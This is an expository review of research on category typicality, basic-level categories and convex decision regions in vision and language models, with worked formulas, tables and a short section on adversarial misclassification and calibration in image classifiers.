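Inbar and Golan applied a similar design to typicality itself. Their human data came from an earlier experiment in which 30 to 33 people looked at five images from one category and picked the most and least typical. Inbar and Golan kept 785 categories in which all five images were clear members. This separates typicality from doubtful membership more cleanly than Lake and colleagues' photographs did.

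They took features from five vision transformers, a type of neural network that processes an image as a set of patches. One had learned to classify ImageNet pictures, and the other four had learned different visual tasks. For each network they fitted a prototype model, an exemplar model and a linear decision-bound model, which made 15 models in all. Each model scored the five images, and the probability of a particular pair of choices rose with the difference between the two scores:

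P(best = a, worst = b) ∝ exp(s_a − s_b)

With five choices for the most typical image and four left for the least typical, a random guess gets both right 5 percent of the time. The best model got both right 15.3 percent of the time. Predictions of each participant's choices from those of the other participants, which serve as the human ceiling, were correct 32.75 percent of the time. The best model's accuracy was therefore a little over a third of the way from chance to the ceiling.

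That model combined class means with the features of the ImageNet classifier, but it was not significantly better than all the others. The decision-bound model, which uses logits, was clearly the most accurate at classifying new images but not the best at predicting typicality. This fits the table above, because the axis that best separates two classes need not rank the members of either class as people do.

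The 15 models had similar accuracy but made different predictions. When Inbar and Golan generated artificial choices from each model, only the model that had produced the choices could predict them up to the ceiling. More human data could therefore separate the models. The existing dataset has only one set of five images per category. Attempts to improve the match by reweighting the features did not carry over to new categories.

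### Typical kinds and unseen prototypes

Rosch's best-known examples are kinds of thing, such as robins and penguins, rather than individual photographs. Vemuri, Shah and Varma (2024), in *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?*, studied kinds from 27 categories. Their typicality data came from 250 people who had listed as many members of a category as they could in 30 seconds. The more people listed an item, the more typical it was considered. For each kind, the researchers averaged a network's features over several images. They then averaged the kinds in each category to get a category mean, and measured the cosine similarity between each kind and this mean.

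The vision networks hardly matched people, with average rank correlations between 0.015 and 0.146. AlexNet, the oldest design, came close to the best network at 0.140, but this was far below its result in the study by Lake and colleagues. Several differences between the two studies could explain the gap. Vemuri and colleagues replaced most backgrounds with plain white, which makes the images unlike those the networks trained on. Their participants also named words instead of judging the images, and people may list a kind because it is familiar, even if it doesn't look like the average member. In addition, a network trained to tell bird species apart has no class called "bird", so training doesn't directly push it to arrange the species around a common centre.

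Adding language to the training raised the correlation with typicality. CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions, reached 0.265 when Vemuri and colleagues measured closeness to the average image of a category. CLIP's own score for how well an image matches the category's name was a worse guide to typicality, with a correlation of 0.095.

Filus and Domańska (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion in *What is the doggest dog?* They examined 42 ImageNet networks, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and mixtures of the two, and used three methods to identify the most and least central members of basic-level categories such as bird and fish. One method depends on a random starting point, and their published code runs it 500 times for each network and category. The networks' rankings had much in common and largely agreed with human judgments. Because all 42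 networks learned from ImageNet, some of the similarity between them could reflect that dataset's contents, such as its shortage of bed pillows. The contrast with the near-zero correlations of Vemuri and colleagues suggests that results depend heavily on the choice of categories, human data and measure of centrality.

A laboratory task avoids some of these complications because the experimenter creates the prototype. In 1968 the psychologists Michael Posner and Steven Keele taught people to sort distorted patterns of nine dots, then tested them on the undistorted originals, which they had never seen. People classified these originals about as accurately as the patterns they had studied, a result called the prototype effect.

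*Replicating Posner & Keele (1968) with Standard Convolutional Neural Networks* (Van Maldegem, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) repeated the task with AlexNet, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18. The networks had already been trained on ImageNet, as a rough substitute for a person's visual experience. Each network learned three classes of dot patterns from four distorted examples per class until it completed two consecutive passes without an error. It then classified the old patterns, the unseen originals, and new patterns with mild or strong distortions. The researchers repeated this for all 20 ways of choosing three classes from six.

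Unlike people, all three networks differed significantly in accuracy between the old patterns and the unseen originals. AlexNet and DenseNet-121 classified the originals more accurately than new distorted patterns, which suggests a weak prototype effect. ResNet-18 classified the originals no better than mildly distorted patterns. Difficulty in learning does not explain why AlexNet differed from people, because it made about 35 errors before mastering the patterns, close to the human average of 37.5.

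The dot task measures accuracy, and an original could be easy to classify even if people would rate another pattern as more typical. With only twelve training patterns, the networks may also have relied on features they had learned for photographs. Van Maldegem and colleagues suggest that a mixture of prototype and exemplar theories may describe the networks best in this setting.

### By-product or partial match

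Lake and colleagues interpret their correlations as evidence that typicality can emerge as a by-product of learning to classify. This was not obvious because, in earlier laboratory studies, people who learned to tell two categories apart were less likely to form prototypes than people who learned to predict missing features. Lake and colleagues suggest that the number of classes may matter. A network with 1,000 classes could learn one prototype for each class or a separate rule for each of the 499,500 pairs of classes, and the prototypes may be easier to learn.

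It is also plausible that training makes scores track typicality. Rosch and Mervis found that items are more typical when they have attributes that are common in their category and rare in rival categories. Those attributes are also useful for classification, so training should increase their weight and give high scores to items that have many of them. In Lake and colleagues' experiment, the match with human ratings improved steadily from the networks' early layers to the late ones, as expected if typicality depends on features that training builds up.

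*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) makes a version of this idea precise. In the network it analyses, learning creates an axis for each distinction between categories, such as birds and fish. The paper defines an item's typicality as its position along that axis, which depends on how features occur together in the training data. It also proves that typicality in this sense correlates with how well the network performs its task. Under this definition, the most typical item is farthest along the axis, so typicality is more like a logit than like closeness to a mean.

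However, better classifiers often do not match people's typicality ratings more closely, which suggests that typicality is not simply a by-product of good classification. GoogLeNet was the best classifier of the three Lake and colleagues tested, but its probabilities had the lowest correlation with human ratings. Inbar and Golan's decision-bound models also classified best but did not predict typicality best.

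Neural collapse is a reason to expect this. In a fully collapsed class, every member would have the same distance to the class mean and the same logit, so neither measure could rank them. New images still vary somewhat, so the measures could partly rank those by typicality.

The evidence therefore only partly supports the by-product account. Training to classify produces features that carry information about typicality, but it does not reward the network for learning an ideal banana or correcting for a dataset with too few bed pillows. Inbar and Golan's modest result, which came from images that clearly belonged to their categories, is probably the better guide to how much typicality a class mean or a logit captures on its own.

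### Best examples in language models

Language models learn about categories from text, where a phrase such as "birds like robins" can directly link an item to its category. In the study by Vemuri and colleagues, language models matched human typicality judgments better than the vision networks did, with average correlations between 0.09 and 0.43. The earlier paper *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) found that typicality moderately influenced how strongly models' outputs supported simple statements about category membership and inferences about categories.

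Later tests show that how well a model's scores match typicality depends heavily on the category. In *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023), models gave a category's name a higher probability when the item in the prompt was more typical. This held for nearly all categories, but the strength of the relation varied widely. Models that fill in a hidden word became less certain as items became less typical, while models that predict the next word became more certain, so a model's certainty is not a reliable sign of typicality either.

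*How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) tested language models on pairs of Italian sentences of the form "X is a type of Y". One sentence in each pair named the category member that came most readily to people's minds, and the other named the member that came least readily. A model passed if it assigned a higher probability to the sentence with the typical member. The models did worse on categories for which people had named many members. Even to people, it may be less clear which member of such a category is the most typical.

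These studies examine the probabilities that models assign, but users see only the answers. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 language models to name one member of each of 96 categories, with prompts such as "Name a tree", and repeated each prompt eight times. "Oak" made up 95 percent of the answers for trees, and "hammer" made up 95 percent for tools. Word frequency alone does not explain these answers. "Potato" is more frequent in written text than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of 828 vegetable answers, while "carrot" made up 92 percent.

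For 20 categories, Parikh compared the models' first answers with those American undergraduates had given in an earlier study. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of them. On average, the most common answer made up 69 percent of the models' responses and 36 percent of the students'. Only 31 percent of students named "oak" as their first tree. "Orange" was the first fruit for 14 percent of students but for only 3 of 828 model responses. One of the two exceptions was countries, where 66 percent of the students named their own.

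Repeated answers from the same model could exaggerate this difference, so Parikh also gave each model one vote for its most frequent answer. The models' answers were still less varied than people's. In the 14 categories with complete human data, the models' most common choice of best example received 75 percent of their votes, while people's most common choice received 34 percent of theirs. Models and people had the same most common choice in only five of these categories.

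The comparison is imperfect because the students wrote lists, of which Parikh used the first item, while the models gave one-word replies. The students also took part around 2004, and a broader group of people would probably have given more varied answers. The models' answers also depend on wording. "Diamond" made up 30 percent of the answers for "a gemstone" but 88 percent for "a precious stone".

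Concentrated answers do not prove that a model lacks a graded ranking, because a model that always names its top choice could still rank all the others in a humanlike order. Parikh found some evidence about where the concentration comes from by examining openly available models at several stages of training. Before any training on example conversations, these models ranked the common answer first among about six leading candidates in 56 to 68 percent of the categories, compared with 17 percent by chance. After that training, the largest model gave the common answer in 54 percent of its replies, up from 23 percent, although part of the increase came from learning to answer questions at all.

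## How basic-level categories arise in learned representations

A photograph of a dalmatian can correctly be labeled "dalmatian", "dog" or "animal", but people usually say "dog". An image classifier has no such default at the start, because whoever assembles its training data decides whether the classes are breeds, kinds of animal or something broader.

### Evidence for a basic level in people

Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) argue in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* that people prefer the middle level because of how attributes cluster in the world. Creatures with feathers usually have wings, while creatures with fur seldom do. On this account, basic-level categories are the broadest ones whose members share many attributes.

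Cue validity is the probability that an object belongs to a category given that it has a certain attribute. A category's score is the sum of the cue validities of the attributes its members share. Suppose items of furniture share 3 attributes with an average cue validity of 0.9, chairs share 9 with an average of 0.7, and kitchen chairs share 10 with an average of 0.2. The totals are 2.7 for furniture, 6.3 for chairs and 2 for kitchen chairs. Furniture scores low because its members have little in common. Kitchen chairs have plenty in common, but nearly all of their shared attributes also apply to other chairs, so each attribute is weak evidence that an object is a kitchen chair.

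The cue validities in this example are invented, but the numbers of attributes are close to the measured ones. Rosch and colleagues asked 200 students to list the attributes of 90 named objects at three levels of generality. Twenty students received each name, and an attribute counted if at least six of them listed it. Furniture had 3 such attributes. Tables, lamps and chairs averaged 9, and narrower types such as kitchen chairs averaged 10.3. After seven judges reviewed the lists, furniture had no shared attributes left.

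Other measures pointed to the same level. When students described how they move when using an object, their descriptions had only one movement in common for furniture, but about 12 for both objects such as chairs and narrower types of those objects. Students shown the averaged outline of two objects of the same basic kind, such as two chairs, named the kind correctly 78 percent of the time. They identified the average of a chair and a bed as furniture no more often than chance unless they recognised one of the two objects in it.

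People also took less time to confirm that a picture matched a basic-level name (535 milliseconds) than a broader name (591) or a narrower one (659). Three-year-olds had to pick the two pictures of the same kind from a set of three. They were right 99 percent of the time when the pair was, for example, two cats, but only 55 percent when it was a cat and a fish.

Tversky and Hemenway found that many of the attributes people list for basic-level categories are parts, but that people rarely list parts for broader categories. Parts may help explain why the measures agree, since the legs and seat of a chair affect both its shape and how someone sits on it.

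Rosch and colleagues found that students treated tree, fish and bird as basic-level categories, rather than maple, trout and sparrow as the researchers had expected. The basic level also seems to depend on knowledge. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) found that people used narrower names as often as basic-level ones in their own field of expertise, and categorised objects just as quickly at the narrower level. The attributes that define a basic level are therefore partly those that a person has learned to notice.

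### Why broad distinctions usually come first

Cue validity can show which categories are useful, but it doesn't explain how a learner finds them. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli work out the order in which a simple network learns distinctions. The network receives the identity of an item, such as a canary, and learns to predict the item's features. It has two layers of weights and is linear, meaning each layer only multiplies and adds.

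A four-item example, adapted from theirs, shows how this works. In the table, 1 and −1 stand for opposite features, and 0 means the feature does not apply.

| Feature | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves (1) or has roots (−1) | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Flies (1) or swims (−1) | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark (1) or petals (−1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Singular value decomposition splits such a table into modes. Each mode links a distinction between items to the features that go with it, and has a strength s. In this table, each row is a separate mode, and its strength is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The distinction between animals and plants has a strength of √4 = 2, while the other two each have a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The broad distinction is stronger because it applies to all four items.

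Let a be the amount of a mode that the network has learned so far. It starts near zero and grows towards s:

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The constant τ sets the overall pace of learning. The factor a is there because each layer's weights change in proportion to the other layer's weights, so progress is slow while both are small. If a starts at a small value ε, the time needed to learn the mode is roughly

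t ≈ (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

This time is inversely proportional to the mode's strength, apart from a slowly changing logarithm. With ε = 0.001, the network learns to separate animals from plants after about 3.8τ and learns the two finer distinctions after about 5.1τ. In a network with only one layer of weights, the factor a is missing and the time is τ ln(s/ε). That network would take 7.6τ to learn the broad distinction and 7.3τ to learn the finer ones, so it would learn all three at almost the same time.

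Saxe and colleagues also analysed larger hierarchies in which features pass down a family tree, with a small chance of changing at each branch. Broader distinctions are always stronger in such data, so the network separates animals from plants first, then birds from fish, and finally one species from another. Earlier simulations of a more complex, nonlinear network showed the same stages, and young children also tend to learn broad distinctions before fine ones.

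The theory also predicts temporary errors. After the network has learned what animals have in common, but before it separates birds from fish, it partly predicts that a salmon can fly, even though no training example paired salmon with flying. This prediction fades as the network learns that distinction. The single-layer network never makes such errors.

### When a middle level comes first

In a hierarchy of this kind, the network always learns "animal" before "bird", so the basic level has no advantage. The order can change if neighbouring categories have many opposite features. Suppose the table had two more rows in which only canary and salmon differ, one for feathers or scales and one for lungs or gills. The distinction between birds and fish would then have a strength of √6, or about 2.45, compared with 2 for the distinction between animals and plants, so the network would learn it first.

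Splitting each of the four items into two varieties that differ in a single feature makes this a middle level. Each of the original rows then applies to twice as many items. The strengths become 3.46 for birds and fish, 2.83 for animals and plants, and 1.41 for two varieties of canary. The network learns the middle level first, then the broad one, and the varieties last.

The general rule uses a measure of how similar two items are, which is found by multiplying their values for each feature and adding up the results. The strength of the distinction between a category and its sibling, meaning another category at the same level within the same broader group, is given by

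s² = (a member's total similarity to its own category) − (its total similarity to the sibling category)

Saxe and colleagues conclude that a middle level can come first if the similarity between sibling categories is negative enough. If every category in the hierarchy divides in the same way, their formula implies that members of sibling categories must be less similar to each other than members of different broad groups. In the example, the similarity is −2 between a canary and a salmon but −1 between a canary and an oak.

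To meet this condition, dogs and cats would have to resemble each other less than dogs resemble trucks, which seems unlikely for photographs and for most lists of attributes. Furniture comes closer, because a lamp and a chair have little in common. The theory therefore explains why broad distinctions come early better than it explains why people prefer the basic level. Saxe and colleagues note that the evidence for a basic level comes mostly from naming, which children learn after their first distinctions, and that some names are more common. But word frequency can't be the whole explanation, because people often learn basic-level categories first even in laboratory tasks that control how often each name appears.

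The theory also gives a mathematical form to the idea that members of a good category share many features with one another and few with outsiders. Suppose K_o objects form a category with K_f characteristic features, in a world of N_o objects and N_f features. Members have each characteristic feature with probability p, and every other pairing of an object with a feature occurs with probability q. The category's coherence is

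C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] · K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f)

If a category's coherence C is 1 or less, the network does not learn the category. For example, suppose there are 1,000 objects and 1,600 features, with p = 0.6 and q = 0.2. A category of 40 objects with 40 characteristic features has a coherence of about 1.26, so the network learns it at least partly. With 30 objects, the coherence falls to 0.95 and the network does not learn it. The formula assumes large numbers of objects and features, and categories that do not contain one another.

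The categories a network learns depend on the whole dataset, and a single feature can change the grouping. In one example, Saxe and colleagues added a feature, such as bright colouring, that only the canary and the rose had. The finer modes then grouped the canary with the rose and the salmon with the oak, although no feature of the salmon or the oak had changed.

### What training labels do

An image classifier's labels usually contain less information about similarity than those lists of features. If the classes are narrow, the label "dalmatian" has no more in common with "poodle" than with "dump truck", and full neural collapse would place all the class means equally far apart. Any tendency to group dogs together must then come from the images. If the labels are at the basic level, such as "dog", training rewards this grouping directly.

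Wang and Cottrell (2015), in *Basic Level Categorization Facilitates Visual Object Recognition*, tested whether basic-level labels help a network learn narrower classes later. They started with the 1,000 ImageNet classes, 118 of which are kinds of dog, and the 860 broader categories above them. Online workers judged whether each was subordinate (narrower than the basic level), basic or superordinate (broader). Wang and Cottrell settled disagreements by hand and ended up with 308 basic-level classes.

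They trained AlexNet on these classes first and then on the original 1,000. In the main version, each narrow class started with the weight vector of its basic-level class, so all the dog breeds started with the vector for "dog". The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

| Training before the final run on 1,000 classes | Top-5 accuracy |
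|---|---|
| None | 80.13% |
| The same 1,000 classes | 81.16% |
| 305 other categories chosen at random | 81.17% |
| 308 basic-level classes, with new output weights | 81.48% |
| 308 basic-level classes, with their weight vectors kept | 82.14% |

About half of the two-point gain came from longer training alone. Basic-level classes added only 0.3 points when the output weights were new, and keeping the basic-level weight vectors added another 0.7. The small advantage of basic-level classes therefore seems to come largely from giving similar classes the same starting point.

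*Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels* (Peterson, Soulos and colleagues, 2018) used the same 308 classes to examine how a deeper network, InceptionV3, arranges classes in its feature space, which accuracy does not measure. A version trained only on the 1,000 narrow classes placed dogs in several separate clusters, while one trained only on basic-level classes placed them in a single tight cluster.

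The basic-level version also had a clearer hierarchy above the basic level. Its images fell into three main branches: dogs, other natural things and artificial things. None of the labels indicated whether a thing was natural or artificial. The version with narrow labels had no clear hierarchy.

Two more versions each started with a different set of labels and then continued with both sets. Both showed the basic-level clustering. This suggests that basic-level labels have a lasting effect at any stage of training, although Peterson and colleagues judged the clusters from tree diagrams and two-dimensional plots, which can distort distances.

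People had also rated the similarity of 7,140 pairs of images. The network's features explained 38 percent of the variation in these ratings after training on narrow labels and 57 percent after training on basic-level labels. Training on narrow labels first and basic-level labels second also gave 57 percent, but the reverse order gave only 41 percent. In that case, the later training on narrow labels left the clusters intact but apparently removed most of the improved match with people. In earlier work, a different network trained only on narrow labels had done about as well as the networks that reached 57 percent, so basic-level labels are not necessary for that match.

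Peterson and colleagues also tested how the networks extend a new word. If people hear "dax" while looking at one dalmatian, they often apply the word to other breeds of dog. After three dalmatians they do so less often. The researchers gave an image q a score that falls with its distance d from the average of the n examples:

score(q) ∝ exp(−n · d)

The version trained with narrow labels barely extended the word to other breeds, while the versions trained with basic-level labels extended it more as people do. Their scores also became more selective after three dalmatians, but this is weaker evidence of a humanlike tendency because the factor n in the formula builds in that selectivity.

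### The names that vision-language models choose

Vision-language models answer in text, so they can name a pictured object at any level of generality. In *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) gave 50 images from each of 565 basic-level categories to Llama 3.2 Vision 11B and Molmo 7B-D, and asked the models to describe each image's main subject in as few words as possible. The category's name appeared in 60 percent of Llama's answers and 52 percent of Molmo's.

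Sawyer and colleagues treat any share above 50 percent as consistent with the human preference. This is a loose test because it only checks whether an answer contains a particular word. "Sports car" would count as a basic-level answer if the category was "car", even though it is narrower. A synonym or a mistaken identification would count against the basic level. Asking for few words may also favour basic-level names, many of which are short.

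Both models used the basic-level name slightly more often for living things than for other objects. When the prompt told them to answer as an expert, they used basic-level names less often, with Llama's share falling to 54 percent and Molmo's to 49 percent. Sawyer and colleagues compare this with the shift that Tanaka and Taylor found in human experts. But the expert prompt also made the models name their profession first, and answers were limited to 30 tokens, so some may have ended before the models named the object.

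These results could reflect the models' visual features or the habits of people who write about pictures. Sawyer and colleagues attribute the preference to human training data, and the effect of the expert prompt fits that explanation. The pictures were the same under both prompts, so the instruction must have caused the change. The categories came from a dataset whose creators chose them partly by how often people use their names, which makes it hard to separate a preference for the basic level from a preference for common words.

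Still, the two explanations are compatible. If most captions for pictures of dalmatians contain the word "dog", they act much like the basic-level labels that Peterson and colleagues used, and may give different breeds more similar features. The naming experiment cannot show whether this happened, because it measured only the models' answers. A better test would compare the features of models trained on the same pictures but with captions at different category levels.

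### Attacks on sibling classes and across broad groups

A hierarchy in feature space affects which errors an attacker can cause most easily. Suppose the class means for dalmatian, poodle and truck all lie at distance 1 from the origin, and each class's weight vector equals its mean. The poodle mean is 30 degrees from the dalmatian mean, and the truck mean is 120 degrees from it on the other side. A picture whose features lie at the dalmatian mean is 0.26 from the decision boundary with poodle (the sine of 15 degrees) and 0.87 from the one with truck (the sine of 60 degrees). An attacker has to move the picture more than three times as far in feature space to reach the truck class as to reach the poodle class.

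An untargeted attack on an image of a dog will tend to produce the wrong breed rather than "truck", because dog breeds are closer to each other in feature space than they are to trucks. This difference in distance may be larger or smaller in pixel space, and it would disappear in feature space if the classes had collapsed to equal spacing.

Robust accuracy, as usually measured, counts mistaking one dog breed for another the same as mistaking a dog for something else. Suppose an attack on 100 photographs of dogs changes the classifier's answer to another breed for 65 of them and to something other than a dog for 25. If the classes are breeds, robust accuracy is 10 percent, but the classifier still recognises 75 of the photographs as dogs. Whether the wrong breed matters depends on the application. It would hardly matter for a system that only has to detect animals on a road, but a similar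 confusion between mushroom species could matter a great deal if one is edible and the other poisonous.

In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak (2021) studied adversarial examples that transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one network also fools another. In 71 percent of these cases, the wrong answer was one of the five classes that had scored highest for the original image. If the original answer was correct, four of those five classes are wrong, so errors spread evenly over the other 999 classes would land there only 0.4 percent of the time. Ozbulak also found that many errors from untargeted attacks were between classes with similar meanings, and recommends considering the class hierarchy when judging whether an attack has succeeded.

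The 71 percent figure does not measure the share of errors between sibling classes. A photograph of a dog with a ball may have "tennis ball" among its five highest-scoring classes, so an error within those five can cross from animals to objects. An error outside the five can also be a similar class, such as a less likely breed. The figure also covers only attacks that transferred, and an attacker with access to the network's weights may cause a different mix of errors.

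## The shape of category regions and the treatment of borderline cases

An attack has to move an input from one class's region of feature space into another's. How far the input must move depends on the shape of the region and how close the input already is to the border. Some inputs are close to a border because people disagree about their category.

### Why the regions are convex

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A filled circle is convex and a crescent is not. *Peeking inside AI brains* (Jensen, 2025) compares a convex region to the area inside a rubber band stretched around a group of points.

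The regions of a softmax layer are always convex. The proof, which Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, take from a textbook, needs only the fact that logits are linear. Suppose the layer assigns two feature vectors, a and b, to class i. Any point on the line between them has the form h = ta + (1 − t)b, with t between 0 and 1. For every rival class j,

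zᵢ(h) − zⱼ(h) = t[zᵢ(a) − zⱼ(a)] + (1 − t)[zᵢ(b) − zⱼ(b)]

Both brackets are positive, because class i has the highest logit at a and at b. The left side is therefore positive too, so h belongs to class i. Softmax does not affect the argument, since the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability.

The same proof covers a classifier that picks the nearest prototype, because comparing distances also reduces to comparing linear scores. The supplement to the journal version, *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2025), proves this case directly from the distances. The resulting regions are called Voronoi cells, and each contains all the points closer to its own prototype than to any other.

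A classifier that assigns each input to the nearest prototype always has convex category regions, but a classifier can also have convex regions without using prototypes. Suppose a classifier has one feature, h, and two classes with logits h and 2h. It picks the second class when h is positive and the first when h is negative, so both regions are convex. But the first class's weight vector is 1, which lies in the second class's region. Neither class's weight vector works as a centre from which the classifier measures distance.

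An exemplar model need not produce convex regions. If one category has stored examples at 0 and 4, and a second category has one at 2, a rule that picks the nearest stored example assigns everything below 1 or above 3 to the first category and everything in between to the second.

### Gärdenfors's hypothesis about human concepts

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed that natural human concepts are convex regions too. In his theory, people represent things as points in a conceptual space whose dimensions are qualities such as colour, weight or taste. Similar things lie close together in this space. If two shades are red, every shade between them should also be red.

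Three arguments support the hypothesis. A learner with convex concepts can generalise from a few examples by filling in the space between them. Two people who have seen different examples of a category can also settle on roughly the same region, which helps them communicate. Finally, convex concepts combine well, because the overlap of two convex regions is convex. If "red" and "round" are convex, so is "red and round". "Red or green" need not be convex, since a line from a red shade to a green one may pass through shades that are neither.

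The hypothesis that natural concepts form convex regions can be tested only if "natural" is defined independently of convexity. Tětková and colleagues cite such a definition from the philosopher Corina Strößner, who describes natural concepts as those that many languages have a word for and that children acquire without much instruction. The result also depends on the choice of dimensions, because a region that is convex in one space can be crescent-shaped in another.

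### Measurements inside trained networks

The proof for softmax applies only to the features that enter the output layer. Tětková and colleagues measured whether the regions are also convex in earlier layers. They used five networks first trained without labels, each on a different kind of data: photographs, wrist-movement recordings, speech, text and microscope images of blood cells. They compared two versions of each network. In one, they trained only a new output layer to recognise the classes. In the other, they also retrained the network itself on the labels, which is called fine-tuning.

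Their first measure follows the definition of convexity. They chose pairs of inputs that the network assigned to the same class, placed ten evenly spaced points on the line between them in a given layer, and ran each point through the remaining layers. Each pair's score was the percentage of points that the network assigned to that same class. In the wrist-movement network before fine-tuning, the average score rose from about 80 percent in the first layer measured to 100 percent in the last, where the proof guarantees it.

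A straight line may pass through positions that no real input occupies, so they used a second measure that stays close to the data. They linked every input to its ten nearest neighbours and found the shortest route along these links between two members of a class. The score is the share of inputs between the two endpoints that belong to the same class. Randomly assigned classes would score about 1/C for C classes, or 25 percent for the four kinds of activity in the wrist-movement data. The measured scores were significantly above this baseline in all five domains, and fine-tuning generally raised both measures.

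Even in the last layer, where every region is convex, the route-based score was below 100 percent, sometimes well below. This can happen if a class consists of separate groups and the shortest route between them runs through another class. This possibility fits Jamroż and Kurdziel's finding that some image classes form several compact clusters.

These scores are based on the network's own labels. A dog that the network labels as a cat counts as part of the cat region, so a high score does not show that the human category is convex. However, there is some evidence that convexity in vision transformers correlates with how well the networks match people's behaviour (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025, *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*).

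Tětková and colleagues also report that classes with more convex regions before fine-tuning were easier to recognise after it. They call the association strong, but the correlations were only 0.24 for the straight-line scores and 0.22 for the route-based scores, so convexity accounted for about 5 or 6 percent of the variation between classes. The relation varied by domain. According to the supplement to *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, a linear fit to the route-based scores explained 7 percent of the variation across 1,000 image classes and less than 1 percent across ten spoken digits. It explained 69 percent for the wrist movements, but with only four classes a good fit is not very informative. The correlations seem too small for useful predictions about individual classes, although Jensen quotes the researchers' hope that convexity could indicate how well a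 model will learn a task.

### Convex in feature space, irregular in pixel space

A region that is convex in the last layer can have almost any shape in pixel space. Suppose a picture is a single greyscale pixel with a value x between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the network's only feature is h = |x − 0.5|, the pixel's distance from mid-grey. The output layer assigns the class "extreme" if h is above 0.3 and "medium" otherwise. Each class is a single interval in feature space, and therefore convex. In pixel space, "extreme" has two separate pieces, the values below 0.2 and those above 0.8. A black pixel and a white one are both "extreme", but their average is mid-grey, which is "medium".

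Many real networks are built from units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Two such units can compute |x − 0.5|. A large network of them divides pixel space into many convex pieces and acts as a linear function within each. The later layers then join pieces into class regions, which may be non-convex or disconnected, as Tětková and colleagues note. If someone averages two photographs of cats pixel by pixel, the classifier may not label the blend as a cat, even though the point halfway between their feature vectors always belongs to the cat class.

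### The distance to the border

For a classifier that picks the nearest prototype, a short formula gives the margin in feature space. Let d₁ be the distance from a point to the nearer of two prototypes, d₂ the distance to the farther one, and D the distance between the prototypes. Then

margin = (d₂² − d₁²) / (2D)

The formula follows from Pythagoras's theorem. Suppose the point lies a distance s along the line from the nearer prototype to the farther one, and a distance r to the side of that line. Then d₁² = s² + r² and d₂² = (D − s)² + r². Subtracting d₁² from d₂² leaves D² − 2Ds, and dividing by 2D gives D/2 − s. This is the point's distance from the border, which crosses the line at D/2.

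If two prototypes are at 0 and 4, a point at 1 is 1 unit from the first and 3 units from the second. The margin is (9 − 1)/8 = 1, which matches the point's distance from the border at 2. If the point moves 3 units parallel to the border, to (1, 3), the squared distances become 10 and 18 and the margin is still 1, although the point is now more than three times as far from its own prototype.

With more than two prototypes, the margin is the smallest value the formula gives for any rival. The rival that gives this value is not always the one nearest to the point. Suppose a point at (1, 0) has its own prototype at (0, 0) and rivals at (0, 2.4) and (4, 0). The first rival is nearer, at a distance of 2.6 compared with 3, but its border is farther away, at 1.2 compared with 1.

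An ordinary output layer has a similar formula. The distance from a point in class i to the border with class j is the difference between the two logits divided by the length of the difference between the weight vectors:

margin = (zᵢ − zⱼ) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖

Both formulas measure distance only in feature space. Converting that distance into a certified margin in pixel space requires a bound on how far a given change in pixels can move the features.

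### Four kinds of hard input

Inputs can be hard to classify for different reasons. Some are ambiguous between categories, such as a drawing that looks like a cat to some people and a dog to others, and a sharper copy would not resolve the ambiguity. Others are degraded, such as a photograph of a cat that is too blurred to identify but would be clear if it were sharper. Some are atypical but clear, such as a hairless cat, which people can recognise as a cat even though few would choose it as the best example of one. An input may also be outside every category, as a teapot is for a classifier that has only the classes "cat" and "dog".

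Ideally, a classifier would divide its probability between cat and dog for the ambiguous drawing, be unsure about the blurred photograph, confidently label the hairless cat and reject the teapot. In all four cases, softmax divides all the probability among the classes it has, so it cannot reject the teapot.

The table illustrates this with invented positions in a feature space where the cat prototype is at (0, 0) and the dog prototype at (4, 0). Each logit is −d²/4, where d is the distance to the class's prototype.

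| Input | Position | Distance to nearest prototype | Margin | Probability of cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous drawing | (2, 0) | 2.0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Blurred cat | (1.5, 1) | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| Hairless cat | (−1.5, 2) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.999 |
| Teapot | (0, 9) | 9.0 | 2 | 0.98 |

The teapot gets almost as high a probability as the hairless cat because it lies well on the cat side of the border, though it is far from both prototypes. The drawing and the blurred photograph both get middling probabilities, which do not show whether a better picture would help. Real inputs of each kind can land elsewhere, such as a blurred photograph deep inside the wrong region or a teapot close to a border.

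### Calibration and abstention

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Among 1,000 pictures whose top class gets a probability of 0.9, it should label about 900 correctly. If it labels only 750 correctly, it is overconfident. Calibration describes groups of inputs, so a single picture cannot show whether a classifier is calibrated. Calibration also does not make a classifier useful. If ten classes are equally common, a program that gives each class a probability of 0.1 for every picture is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell the classes apart.

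Calibration depends on the scale of the logits as well as on the borders. In the table, multiplying every logit by four would leave each input in the same class but raise the blurred cat's probability from 0.73 to 0.98. A common correction instead divides all logits by a temperature, which engineers choose using labelled pictures from outside the training set. With a temperature of 2, logits of 4, 2 and 1 give probabilities of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14 instead of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the top class stays the same.

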